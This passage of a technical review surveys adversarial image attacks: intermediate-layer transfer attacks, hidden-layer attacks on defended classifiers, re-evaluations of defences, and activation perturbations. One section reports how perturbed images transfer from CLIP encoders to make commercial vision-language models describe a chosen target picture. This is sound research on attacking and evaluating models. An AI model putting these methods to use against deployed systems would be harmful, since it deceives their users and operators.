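| SENet18 | 44.4 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 30.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 35.1 | 30.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6 | 35.8 | 45.1 | 37.7 |

ILA strengthened the attack on every unseen network, though it slightly weakened the attack on the source network. It gained 17 to 23 points over I-FGSM but only 3 to 7 over MI-FGSM, so momentum alone achieves a good part of what ILA adds to the plain attack. ILA transferred better when the first stage used plain I-FGSM to supply the direction than when it used momentum.

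If the attacker instead chooses the layer to suit the source model, ILA beats I-FGSM on that model too, reducing ResNet18's accuracy to 1.8 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for I-FGSM. I-FGSM therefore failed to find an adversarial example that existed for at least 1.5 per cent of the images. Huang and colleagues suggest that the projection loss is easier to optimise.

The paper reports even larger gains over an attack called DeepFool, such as a fall in SENet18's accuracy from 87.4 to 43.7 per cent. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the two attacks probably changed the images by different amounts, although both were allowed up to ε. DeepFool searches for roughly the nearest image that changes the label, so it can stop well short of ε, while ILA keeps increasing the perturbation until it reaches the limit.

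The other 2019 attack, from *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* by Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, resembles the imitation attack of Sabour and colleagues. It pushes an image's hidden activations towards those of an image from another class. They call it the Activation Attack, but it changes only pixels and is a feature-targeted attack in this report's terms. Their main comparison uses ε = 0.07, about 18/255, and the strongest competitor is a momentum attack on the output.

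With DenseNet-121 as the source and ResNet-50 as the victim on CIFAR-10, the hidden-layer loss caused an error 91.5 per cent of the time, against 84.1 for the output loss. The gap was much wider when only the attacker's chosen label counted as a success, at 75.1 per cent against 42.5. On ImageNet, the hidden-layer loss caused errors on 80.6 per cent of images, against 47.8 for the output loss, but it produced the chosen label on only 2.6 per cent, against 2.3. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the low success rate for chosen labels to the ImageNet models, which misclassify about a quarter of ordinary images and seem to arrange their classes less consistently from one network to another.

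These figures overstate the attack's success because they are for the best layer, chosen after seeing the results on the victim. However, the ranking of layers hardly changed from one victim to another, so an attacker could choose the layer by testing on a second network of their own. The best depth varied with the source network and the data. It was late in DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, in the middle of VGG19, and early to middle in DenseNet-121 on ImageNet.

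### Why a middle layer may transfer better than the output

A common assumption is that networks trained on similar data learn similar features in their earlier layers and differ more in how they turn those features into labels. An attack on the source model's output can fool that model by exploiting its last few layers, which the victim model does not share. If the attack has to disturb the shared features instead, more of its effect should carry over to the victim.

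Two papers from 2020 measured an attack's disruption at each layer by how much it raised the apparent probability of the target class. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) found that a momentum attack on the output caused very little disruption in the source model's early layers or anywhere in the victim model. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) found that the attacks that transferred best caused high disruption throughout the networks. This is a correlation, and disruption does not guarantee success. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* also describes images whose intermediate features indicate the target class with near certainty, but which the network still labels differently.

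ILA works best somewhat later than the earliest layers, even though the assumption about shared features would seem to favour those. Huang and colleagues explain this using the best transfer direction, their term for the change within the budget that would fool the most networks in a large collection. They estimated it with a perturbation designed to fool all four of their test networks at once. In the early layers, the shift caused by I-FGSM points well away from the shift caused by this perturbation. The angle between the two shifts shrinks with depth, so v becomes a better guide to the best transfer direction.

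Later layers also suit the projection loss. Maximising a dot product with v treats the boundary between classes as a flat surface perpendicular to v. This approximation becomes more accurate for the source model as fewer nonlinear steps remain before the output, and at the last layer the source model's boundary is flat. But the boundary shared by many different networks is probably not flat there, so ILA overfits to the source model close to the output and its adversarial examples transfer less well.

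Huang and colleagues tested both halves of this explanation. When they replaced v with the direction of the perturbation that fools all four networks, transfer improved most for the early layers, where v had been the poorest guide. This result is suggestive, but some improvement was inevitable because they had used the victim networks to compute the new direction. They also added three linear layers near the end of ResNet18, with or without nonlinear activations between them. ILA's transfer fell off less in the late layers of the version with activations, as the explanation predicts.

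*FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) attacks image segmentation networks, which label every pixel. The paper notes that such a network gives separate cars in a street scene very similar features, and that attacks on the output leave this similarity largely intact. Its attack first makes the features of similar regions less alike, then gradually puts more weight on moving all the features away from their clean values. The paper reports that, under an ℓ∞ budget, this attack transfers better than several output attacks designed for segmentation.

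### A smaller disturbance that does more damage

ILA is based on the idea that a larger hidden disturbance is better, provided it roughly follows a harmful direction. Li and colleagues examined how closely it must follow that direction. In a test with two VGG-19 networks that shared their early layers, ILA's shift had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with v, so the part of the shift perpendicular to v was 44 per cent as long as the whole shift. When two shifts went equally far along v, the one with the larger perpendicular part raised the victim's loss less. ILA's shift did less damage than a smaller one pointing exactly along v.

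Instead of lengthening the shift directly, which could put it out of reach, their method, intermediate-level perturbation decay or ILPD, shrinks it during the search:

maximise L(g(f(x) + (f(x + δ) − f(x))/γ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attack computes the hidden shift that δ causes, divides it by γ, and passes the original activations plus this smaller shift to the later layers. If δ raises one activation from 2.0 to 5.0 and γ = 10, the later layers receive 2.3. The search has to find a δ that raises the loss despite this reduction. The victim model receives the altered image, with the full effect of δ. With γ = 1 the method is an ordinary output attack, so ILPD is an output loss computed from an artificial hidden state.

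Li and colleagues measured the victim's average cross-entropy on images from two separate attacks, ILA and ILPD. It was 4.08 for ILA and 4.54 for ILPD, even though ILPD disturbed the hidden layer less, so a larger disturbance does not always produce a higher loss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 1.7 and 1.1 per cent for the true label. Both are so low that ILPD may not have caused many more wrong answers than ILA.

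Li and colleagues measured success rates on ImageNet, running each attack for 100 steps at ε = 8/255 with a ResNet-50 as the source and averaging over 13 victim models. I-FGSM succeeded 22.4 per cent of the time, MI-FGSM 28.6 per cent and ILPD 57.1 per cent. ILA++, a successor to ILA that estimates its guide by linear regression, reached 47.0 per cent. DI²-FGSM, which uses an ordinary output loss but randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, came within about a tenth of a point of ILA++. Combining ILPD with DI²-FGSM raised the rate to 63.2 per cent. Some of ILPD's lead over I-FGSM may come from random noise that Li and colleagues added to the clean images to match ILA++.

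The paper attributes the gain to better gradient alignment, not to a large hidden disturbance. An attack transfers when the source's gradient with respect to the pixels resembles the victim's, and this resemblance fades as an ordinary attack proceeds. After some steps, the source's prediction is badly wrong, while the victim's is less so. Their predicted probabilities differ, and so do their sets of active ReLU units. Replacing either of these in the source with the victim's values made the attack transfer much better. ILPD can't use the victim's values, but it evaluates the later layers near the clean activations, where the two networks still agree more closely. With ILPD, the gradients stayed better aligned, and by the hundredth step its success rate was 4 points above I-FGSM's in that experiment.

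Li and colleagues argue that ILA benefits in the same way because v is approximately proportional to the gradient of the loss at the clean activations. But they derive this proportionality from a first-order expansion, which relates the change in loss to v · ∇L and does not require v and ∇L to point the same way. ILA's objective does keep v fixed, so v does not change as the attack increasingly disrupts the source model's later layers.

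ILPD works across a range of layers, not only those in the middle of the network. On ResNet-50, its average success rate was above 53 per cent at every position from the first to the eleventh.

### Attack families under one protocol

Researchers who introduce an attack choose which others to compare it with, so a common protocol is a useful check. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks. For the untargeted attacks, they mostly used ResNet-50 as the source model, with ε = 16/255, ten steps and 1,000 images. They found that many newer methods failed to beat older ones missing from their original comparisons.

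The table shows a selection. The last column averages the twelve models other than the source, five of which have defences.

| Attack | Where the loss is computed | Success on the source, per cent | Average on unseen models, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Output | 99.6 | 22 |
| MI-FGSM | Output | 99.9 | 33 |
| ILA | Hidden layer | 98.7 | 35 |
| ILPD | Output, with the hidden shift shrunk | 97.9 | 60 |
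| BFA | Hidden layer | 98.4 | 69 |
| MEF | Output | 99.3 | 76 |
| OPS | Output | 99.8 | 90 |

BFA is the best of the hidden-layer attacks. It weights each feature to try to suppress those that matter only to the source network and strengthen those that other networks use. MEF looks for a perturbation whose neighbours are also harmful, on the theory that a flat peak in the loss is less specific to one network. OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and perturbations.

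In this test ILA barely improves on momentum, and the best output attacks beat every hidden-layer attack. ILA did outperform I-FGSM in 2019, but I-FGSM is a weak baseline. Attacks can avoid overfitting to the source model without using a hidden-layer loss, and some of the methods that do so work better in this test.

The comparison fixes the pixel budget and the number of steps, but not the number of gradients computed per step, so attacks that average over many altered copies of an image use more computation than ILA. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines the approaches by adding random input transformations to several feature-level attacks. It reports that its own method, SAFER, beats the best existing one by 2.8 to 3.9 points on unseen models, but notes that feature-level attacks may be slightly less effective on the source model.

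An attentive viewer can often see the noise at 16/255. In *The strength of Nesterov's accelerated gradient in boosting transferability*, Lin and Long (2025) re-ran several feature-level attacks at 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the original papers. One was FIA, which suppresses the hidden features that contribute most to the correct answer. They compared these attacks with their own method, Diff-AdaNAG, which uses an output loss computed on a copy of the image that a diffusion model has cleaned up.

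On the source models, FIA succeeded on 89 to 99.6 per cent of images and Diff-AdaNAG on 90 to 99.4. On unseen models, FIA averaged 46 per cent and Diff-AdaNAG 47. These averages exclude two VGG victim models, for which many of the published figures are identical. FIA did better when the source was an Inception network, and Diff-AdaNAG when it was a VGG or a ResNet. The table does not include plain PGD, so it does not show whether a hidden-layer loss still helps at 4/255.

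At the same ε, FIA changed images more visibly than Diff-AdaNAG did. FIA's images scored 0.06 to 0.07 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, while Diff-AdaNAG's scored 0.02 to 0.03.

Success rates measured under different protocols are not comparable. Wang and colleagues found that FIA fooled Inception-v3 about 40 per cent of the time with ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 16/255. Lin and Long found a rate of 51 per cent with ResNet-152 and a budget of only 4/255. Their rate was higher despite the smaller budget, probably because they drew 500 images at random and counted every misclassified one as a success, which would include images that Inception-v3 gets wrong without any attack.

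### Feature alignment against commercial vision-language models

Many vision-language models have an image encoder that turns a picture into a set of vectors, which a language model then processes along with the user's question. These vectors are the encoder's output, but they are hidden activations of the full system. An attacker who cannot see a commercial model's encoder can perturb an image so that its features in public encoders match those of a chosen target, and hope that the perturbed image also fools the commercial model.

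In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) do this with three versions of CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions. They alter a picture so that a model describes a different, target picture. Each CLIP model produces one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch, and the attack moves both kinds closer to the target's. For the patches, it uses only the components that vary quickly from one patch to the next, which tend to mark the main subject. It also filters fine detail out of the pixel gradient before each step, because that detail is more likely to be specific to the three CLIP models.

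The victim model captions the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates how similar the captions are. A rating above 0.5 counts as a success. With ε = 16/255 and 1,000 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, 76.8 on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8 on Gemini 3 Flash. The strongest earlier method, M-Attack-V2, reached 37.9, 64.5 and 47.5. Yuan and colleagues switched off its retrieval of extra target pictures so that both methods used a single target. Versions of the three models that reason before answering were about as vulnerable. The experiment does not compare hidden-layer losses with output losses, because all the competing methods rely on features or embeddings in some form and none optimises the words that a complete vision-language model produces.

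Much of the success depends on using several source encoders. With a single CLIP encoder, the rates fell to 6 per cent on GPT-5.4, 23 on Claude and 14 on Gemini.

The pixel budget matters just as much. Yuan and colleagues varied it on 100 pairs and averaged over the same three models:

| ε | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, per cent | 4.0 | 28.3 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

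The attack almost always fails at 4/255 and succeeds seven times as often at 8/255. At 32/255 it usually works, but the change to the image is well above what researchers normally treat as imperceptible. The success rate also depends on the similarity threshold. Counting any similarity above 0.3 as a success raises the rate on GPT-5.4 at 16/255 from 44.5 to 75.4 per cent for the same images.

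## Using hidden layers against classifiers trained to resist attack

An attacker with full access to a classifier doesn't need transfer, so the earlier proof applies. At an equal pixel budget, a hidden-layer loss can outperform an output loss only where the output attack misses adversarial examples that exist within the budget. On defended classifiers, the output attack often misses many of them. The most common defence is adversarial training, which creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Many other defences mainly cause gradient masking, in which the gradient stops pointing towards nearby adversarial examples although they still exist.

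Researchers judge a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy for those images, because a stronger attack might fool the classifier on more of them. When two attacks use the same perturbation budget ε, the one that leaves the lower robust accuracy is stronger.

### How LAFEAT reads the hidden layers

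In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) began with seven defended classifiers that had good reported results against PGD. They ran PGD against a single hidden layer, ignoring the output, and found that the classifiers often misclassified the resulting images. Their full attack, LAFEAT, uses the hidden layer and the output together.

1. Freeze the classifier and attach a small readout to each of its blocks of layers. A readout averages each feature map over the whole image and applies one linear layer to produce a score for every label. Train the readouts on ordinary training images with cross-entropy.
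2. Choose the block whose readout helps the attack most. This was usually the last but one, though in one defence it was the sixth from the end.
3. Combine the output's scores z with the readout's scores z′ as (1 − w)·z/d + w·z′/d′. Here d and d′ are the true label's lead over its nearest rival in each set of scores, and w is the weight on the hidden layer.
4. Change the pixels to raise the cross-entropy of the combined scores, and project back into the ball after each step.
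5. Whenever the readout is already wrong, set w to 0 for that step. Stop when the output itself is wrong.

(The paper's main formula uses β for the weight on the hidden layer, but its pseudocode uses β for the weight on the output.)

Dividing by the lead addresses the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy. After the division, the true label leads by exactly 1 in either set of scores, so its probability computed from those scores is at most 73 per cent, however confident the network was. The gradient with respect to the scores can no longer round to zero. LAFEAT also uses momentum, shrinks its steps from 2ε towards zero, and tries each wrong label in turn. The best w differs between defences, so the attack tries several values and counts an image as fooled if any of them works.

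### Robust accuracy under three attacks

Yu and colleagues compared LAFEAT with 100-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one looks for the nearest adversarial example, and one searches at random without gradients. None of them uses a hidden-layer loss. The table shows six of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences they tested, all at 8/255 except TRADES, which was tested at the almost identical 0.031.

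| Accuracy, per cent | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 88.25 | 63.26 | 60.04 | 59.97 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.50 | 53.08 | 52.98 |
| MMA training | 83.28 | 47.29 | 40.21 | 39.84 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 69.01 | 36.64 | 36.02 |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 93.29 | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.16 |
| Manifold regularization | 90.84 | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.22 |

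LAFEAT beat AutoAttack on all 20 defences and on four more for CIFAR-100, but usually by very little. On twelve of the 20, the gap was between 0.06 and 0.16 percentage points, or 6 to 16 of the 10,000 test images. The largest gap was 2.26 points. LAFEAT also needed somewhat less computation, with at most 6,000 passes through the network per image compared with AutoAttack's 8,300. Running it for up to 100,000 passes lowered accuracy by no more than another 0.1 points.

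The gap between PGD and AutoAttack is far larger. A classifier trained with manifold regularization appears to keep 78 per cent accuracy under PGD but keeps almost none under AutoAttack. So better attacks on the output could find most of the adversarial examples that plain PGD missed, without using hidden layers.

### Why the gain comes from better search

LAFEAT and AutoAttack search the same perturbation ball and succeed only if the original classifier's output is wrong, so LAFEAT's higher success rate can only come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

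The speed of the attack supports this explanation. On TRADES, an untargeted version of LAFEAT overtook AutoAttack's most effective component in 15 iterations, although that component had ten restarts of 100 iterations each. On three other defences, LAFEAT needed 4, 25 and 160 iterations. Yu and colleagues suggest that a defence can flatten the output's loss around an image without flattening the hidden features, in which case the readout still gives the search a gradient to follow.

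The hidden layer's contribution to the attack depends on the defence. Yu and colleagues trained one network with ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy was 47.06 per cent under PGD, 41.21 under LAFEAT without the hidden readout, and 41.05 under the full LAFEAT attack. The readout accounts for only 0.16 of the 6 points gained over PGD. They then trained a second network whose hidden readouts also had to withstand attack. It kept 41.26 per cent accuracy, correctly classifying about 20 more images than the first network did under the full attack.

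Hidden layers mattered more in a test on 14 published defences, including several whose robustness PGD had badly overestimated. Adding the hidden readout lowered accuracy more than adding any of the other three tactics (the rescaled loss, the shrinking steps and the multiple targets). The attack beat AutoAttack on nine of the 14 defences with those three tactics alone, and on all 14 with the readout as well. However, adding the readout also added a search over w, so part of its benefit may come from having more attempts at each image.

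Yu and colleagues conclude that robustness "should no longer be viewed from a holistic perspective". This is reasonable advice for finding adversarial examples, but robust accuracy depends only on the labels the whole network gives to images within the perturbation budget. LAFEAT can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, and only a complete search or a proof can show how far that bound is from the true value.

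Output losses have also improved since then. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define their loss as the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the true label. Like the margin in the earlier proof, this loss is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. They report that an attack using this loss beats other single attacks on leading defended models, but they do not list LAFEAT among those attacks.

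### Attacks aimed at one depth

LAFEAT works because a perturbation that fools a hidden readout also tends to push the output towards an error. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, studied a network where this mostly did not happen. They adapted a ResNet152, a 152-layer classifier, to CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. At each of 54 depths, they trained a linear probe, a single linear layer that predicts the label from the activations at that depth.

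The first attack, on the final output at 8/255, also fooled the probes near the end. Accuracy at all other depths fell only slightly, and the attacker's chosen label became likely only in the very last layers. An image of a dog that the network misclassifies as a car therefore keeps mostly dog-like features through most of the layers. This fits the earlier finding that output attacks cause little disruption in a network's early layers.

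They then attacked probes at five depths, from the first to the last, one at a time and with the same 8/255 budget. The attacked probe's accuracy fell to zero, while probes at distant depths kept most of theirs. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and attacking one group generally had little effect on the other two.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who found that attacks on a middle layer scrambled the later features and the output even in an ordinarily trained network. The readouts may explain part of the difference. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes use every activation at every position, so an attacker may be able to fool them with fine patterns that later layers ignore. LAFEAT's readouts use only averages over the image, and an attack that shifts those averages seems more likely to affect later layers. Neither paper tests this explanation,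 and the networks also differ in depth and design.

The probe experiment does not show whether a single perturbation could fool the probes at every depth at once, because each attack optimised the loss of only one probe.

### A defence built from hidden layers, and its re-evaluation

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on the assumption that it is hard to fool layers at many depths at once. The network receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, small shifts and colour changes. Probes at many depths then score the labels, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax subtracts each probe's highest score from all of that probe's scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score across the probes from all of that label's scores. It uses each label's third-highest value as the final score, so one or two badly fooled probes cannot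 decide the answer.

The best version without adversarial training combined three such networks. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it kept 72 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack's version for randomised defences. The leading adversarially trained models at the time had 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 43 per cent on CIFAR-100. The 72 per cent figure came from only 128 test images.

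Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the released code and wrote an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. They found that the random changes to the image and the CrossMax rule both masked the gradient. In one check, they rebuilt the last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, but the original evaluation's attack found it only 60 per cent of the time.

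Their attack avoids the masking in stages. It computes gradients on a copy of the network that simply averages the probes' scores, then tests the resulting images on the real defence. It also averages each gradient over many random draws of the noise. The stages in rows three to six of the table are cumulative.

| Accuracy at 8/255, per cent | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
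| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Gradients from the averaging copy | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of two attacks on each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

These figures come from 100 test images and vary by a few points between runs, but the fall is much too large to be due to chance. AutoAttack had overestimated the CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 50 points. Attacking through the averaging copy is a way of attacking hidden layers, because the copy's loss depends on the probes at all the chosen depths. The attack's success shows that a single perturbation within 8/255 can usually fool enough depths to change the combined answer, even when attacks on individual depths have mostly local effects.

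The first version of the re-evaluation also exceeded its perturbation budget. It reported accuracy near zero, which Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the code applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's image instead of from the original. By the fourth round, the total change had reached about 30.5/255, and the code allowed up to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack. They now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

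An attack can leave the ball during the search as long as it returns before the end. One of the two attacks in the corrected evaluation does this deliberately. It starts at three times the budget, drops to twice the budget, and spends the last 40 per cent of its steps at the actual budget of 8/255.

Fort ran his own bounded attack on a larger model and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the 14 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found, because the models differ. He also questions whether every successful attack at 8/255 is a real failure of the classifier. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of labels, most people chose the same wrong labels as the model. Two pictures are very little evidence, but 8/255 is a convention, and some changes of that size may be meaningful to people.

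### Setting the budget inside the network

Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, apply the budget to a chosen hidden layer instead of the pixels, limiting how far each neuron's value may change. The attack still changes pixels to cause a wrong output. Using the same fixed limit for every neuron worked badly, because a change of 1.0 can be trivial for one neuron and drastic for another.

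They therefore measure the change to each neuron in quantiles of its activations over the training images. If the budget is 10 percentage points and an image puts the neuron at its median, the attack may move it anywhere between the 40th and 60th percentiles. If the neuron's activations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that range is −0.25 to 0.25. Large values are rare, so the same budget allows a larger change near the top of the distribution. A neuron that starts at the 95th percentile, about 1.64, may fall to 1.04 or rise to the top of its range.

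Unlike a relative budget, a quantile budget can't be made tighter or looser by rescaling neurons one at a time, because multiplying a neuron's activations by any positive factor leaves their percentiles unchanged. The choice of layer still matters. Xu and colleagues set the limits before a ReLU, because the ReLU turns all negative values into zero and so hides even large changes among them. They also make sure that no connection bypasses the restricted layer. They enforce the budget with a soft penalty that grows steeply near each limit, so small violations can occur.

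Xu and colleagues compare their attack with BIM, another name for I-FGSM, but the two attacks do not share an ε because their budgets are measured differently. The target is a ResNet152 adversarially trained on ImageNet, and an attack succeeds if the true label drops out of the network's top five. BIM has a pixel budget of 4 per cent of the brightness range, about 10/255. Xu and colleagues' attack is limited to a fixed share of the average quantile change that BIM causes.

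| Attack | Success, per cent | Largest pixel change | ℓ2 pixel distance | Largest quantile change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 58 | 0.04 | 14.5 | 0.65 |
| Xu and colleagues, 10 per cent share | 61 | 0.11 | 6.7 | 0.06 |
| Xu and colleagues, 40 per cent share | 97 | 0.22 | 21.8 | 0.26 |

(The last column is for the first of three restricted layers.)

The first two attacks succeed about equally often, and each exceeds the other's budget. Xu and colleagues' attack changes some pixels almost three times as much as BIM is allowed to, while BIM moves some neurons ten times as far through their distributions as Xu and colleagues' attack is allowed to. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, so the proof about perfect output attacks does not apply. Xu and colleagues' attack has less than half of BIM's ℓ2 distance, but BIM is designed for the ℓ∞ norm and does nothing to keep the ℓ2 distance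 small. A fair ℓ2 comparison would need an output attack with an ℓ2 budget.

In reaching its 97 per cent success rate, the attack also changed pixels by up to 56/255. Xu and colleagues take the success rate as evidence that adversarial training has little effect on their attack, but they note that changes this large are usually far larger than those existing defences aim to protect against.

They prefer to compare attacks by how visible the changes are. People saw an original and an altered picture for five seconds and chose the one that looked unreal. At the 40 per cent share, viewers mistook the altered picture for the real one 36 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they could not tell the two apart. BIM at half its usual budget was about equally hard to spot, but succeeded on only 37 per cent of images. The hidden budget is therefore an advantage for an attacker who must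 avoid notice, but this result is not evidence that hidden layers offer a stronger attack within a fixed pixel ball.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The defences in the LAFEAT comparison are now mainly of historical interest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. The best of its 98 CIFAR-10 models keeps 75.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with about 60 per cent for the best model Yu and colleagues attacked. The average is 53.44 per cent, and none of the 98 dates from after 2024. Robustness still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best model labels 93.6 per cent of them correctly, against 99.5 per cent for the best undefended classifier.

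Even the best model on this list fails on about a quarter of small images from ten categories. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to small bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and attributes part of the slow progress to weak evaluations.

AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool RobustBench uses, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it, along with PGD and other standard attacks, to evaluate a defence that adjusts hidden activations. A good AutoAttack score is weak evidence for defences that add randomness or combine layers in unusual ways, unless they also withstand an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already argued that any proposed defence must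 be tested against adaptive attacks.

Researchers have also begun to test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that methods for judging attacks have not kept up with the attacks, and presents AttackBench, a common protocol with a public ranking of attack implementations. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break image defences by writing the attack code on their own. If they can do this reliably, adaptive evaluation could become a routine check instead of a separate research project for each defence.

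## Perturbing activations directly in image classifiers

Activation attacks perturb hidden layers directly, whereas feature-targeted attacks must change the pixels. Gupta and colleagues ran an activation attack and an ordinary input attack on the same image classifiers, mainly to learn whether perturbed activations transfer to other networks, as adversarial images often do.

### Ten networks and one shared perturbation

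They trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each to about 95 per cent accuracy. The classifiers differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance events in training.

1. Take 20 images from one class, A, and choose another class, B, as the wanted answer.
2. Choose where to add the perturbation: to the pixels, or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.
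3. Search for a single perturbation that makes the network answer B for all 20 images. Its ℓ∞ bound is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0, and the search uses one, three, five or seven of the networks at once.
4. Add the same perturbation at the same place in a network that the search did not use, and count how often that network answers B.

Researchers call such a perturbation universal, because one perturbation has to work for many images.

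Both attacks succeeded on the networks used in the search. On other networks, the input perturbations worked about as well or slightly less well, while the activation perturbations mostly failed. (The paper shows these results as scatter plots and gives no success rates in the text.) Activation perturbations at layer 1 did sometimes transfer. Raising the bound made the activation attack stronger on the networks used in the search, but neither that nor searching with more networks helped it transfer.

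An attack counts as a success here only if the network answers B. The activation perturbations may have pushed the unseen networks into other wrong answers, but the paper does not report how often those networks stayed correct. Counting any wrong answer as a success can give a much higher rate, as it did in Inkawhich and colleagues' tests on ImageNet.

The failure to transfer is also only a small obstacle for a real attacker, because anyone who can write into a network's activations can usually compute a new attack on that network.

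### The same bounds for pixels and activations

Gupta and colleagues use the same four numbers as bounds in both spaces. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times the usual 8/255. Stevinson and colleagues, who also attack CIFAR-10 classifiers, use budgets of 2/255 to 8/255. A bound of 1.0 effectively sets no limit. If the attack clips pixels to the valid range, a perturbation of +1 or −1 at every entry turns all images into the same pattern of zeros and ones.

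The bounds may be less extreme than that. Many classifiers first rescale the pixels to a standard deviation of 1, and the paper does not state whether ε applies before or after this step. The standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixels is about a quarter of the full range, so if ε applies after rescaling, the four bounds would run from about 16/255 to 64/255, which is still two to eight times the usual budget.

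Large pixel budgets make transfer easier. At 64/255, a perturbation can contain recognisable parts of an object from class B, which any competent classifier should respond to. In Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, at just under 4/255, a plain output attack was far weaker on unseen networks than on the network used to create it. Their attack was untargeted and not universal, so the experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the ResNet18 experiment probably shows a sharper contrast between input and activation attacks than it would at an ordinary pixel budget.

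A bound of 0.25 on activations has no fixed meaning, because rescaling a layer can change the bound's effect without changing the network's function. The paper does not report the typical size of the activations at the four layers, or compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. The layers also differ in width. In a common version of ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, the number of activations falls from 65,536 near the input to 512 just before the output. Changing every activation by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 64 in the wide layer and 5.7 in the narrow one, compared with 13.9 for the 3,072 values in an image. So we can't tell from the experiment whether pixels or activations are easier to attack at an equal budget.

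The comparison between attacked and unseen networks is more reliable. Both receive the same perturbation at the same layer, and their activations are probably of similar size because all ten networks had the same training. The perturbation works on the attacked network but not on the unseen one, so its size can't be the only reason it fails.

### Why a rotated copy resists the attack

Gupta and colleagues explain the failure with a pair of simplified networks. The first computes hidden activations φ(x) and the output w · φ(x), where w is a fixed readout. The second has hidden activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and readout Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel:

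(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

Both networks therefore give the same output for every input, so an input attack transfers perfectly. An activation attack adds the same vector η to both hidden layers. It changes the first network's output by w · η and the second's by w · (Qη), which usually differ.

To find out how different, suppose that Q is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) and that the attack has an ℓ2 budget of ε. The best perturbation for the first network is η = εw/‖w‖. The transfer ratio R is its effect on the second network divided by its effect on the first:

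R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖².

R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation sends w to a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions, where H is the number of activations. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of the H coordinates add to 1 and have the same average, so the average of R² is 1/H, which is also the variance of R because its mean is 0.

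The last hidden layer of ResNet18 has H = 512, so the standard deviation of R is 1/√512, or 0.044, and the mean of |R| is 0.035. The attack typically has about 4 per cent of its original effect on the second network, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues also prove that the chance of |R| reaching t is at most 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For H = 512, the chance of 20 per cent transfer or more, in either direction, is therefore below 1 in 13,000.

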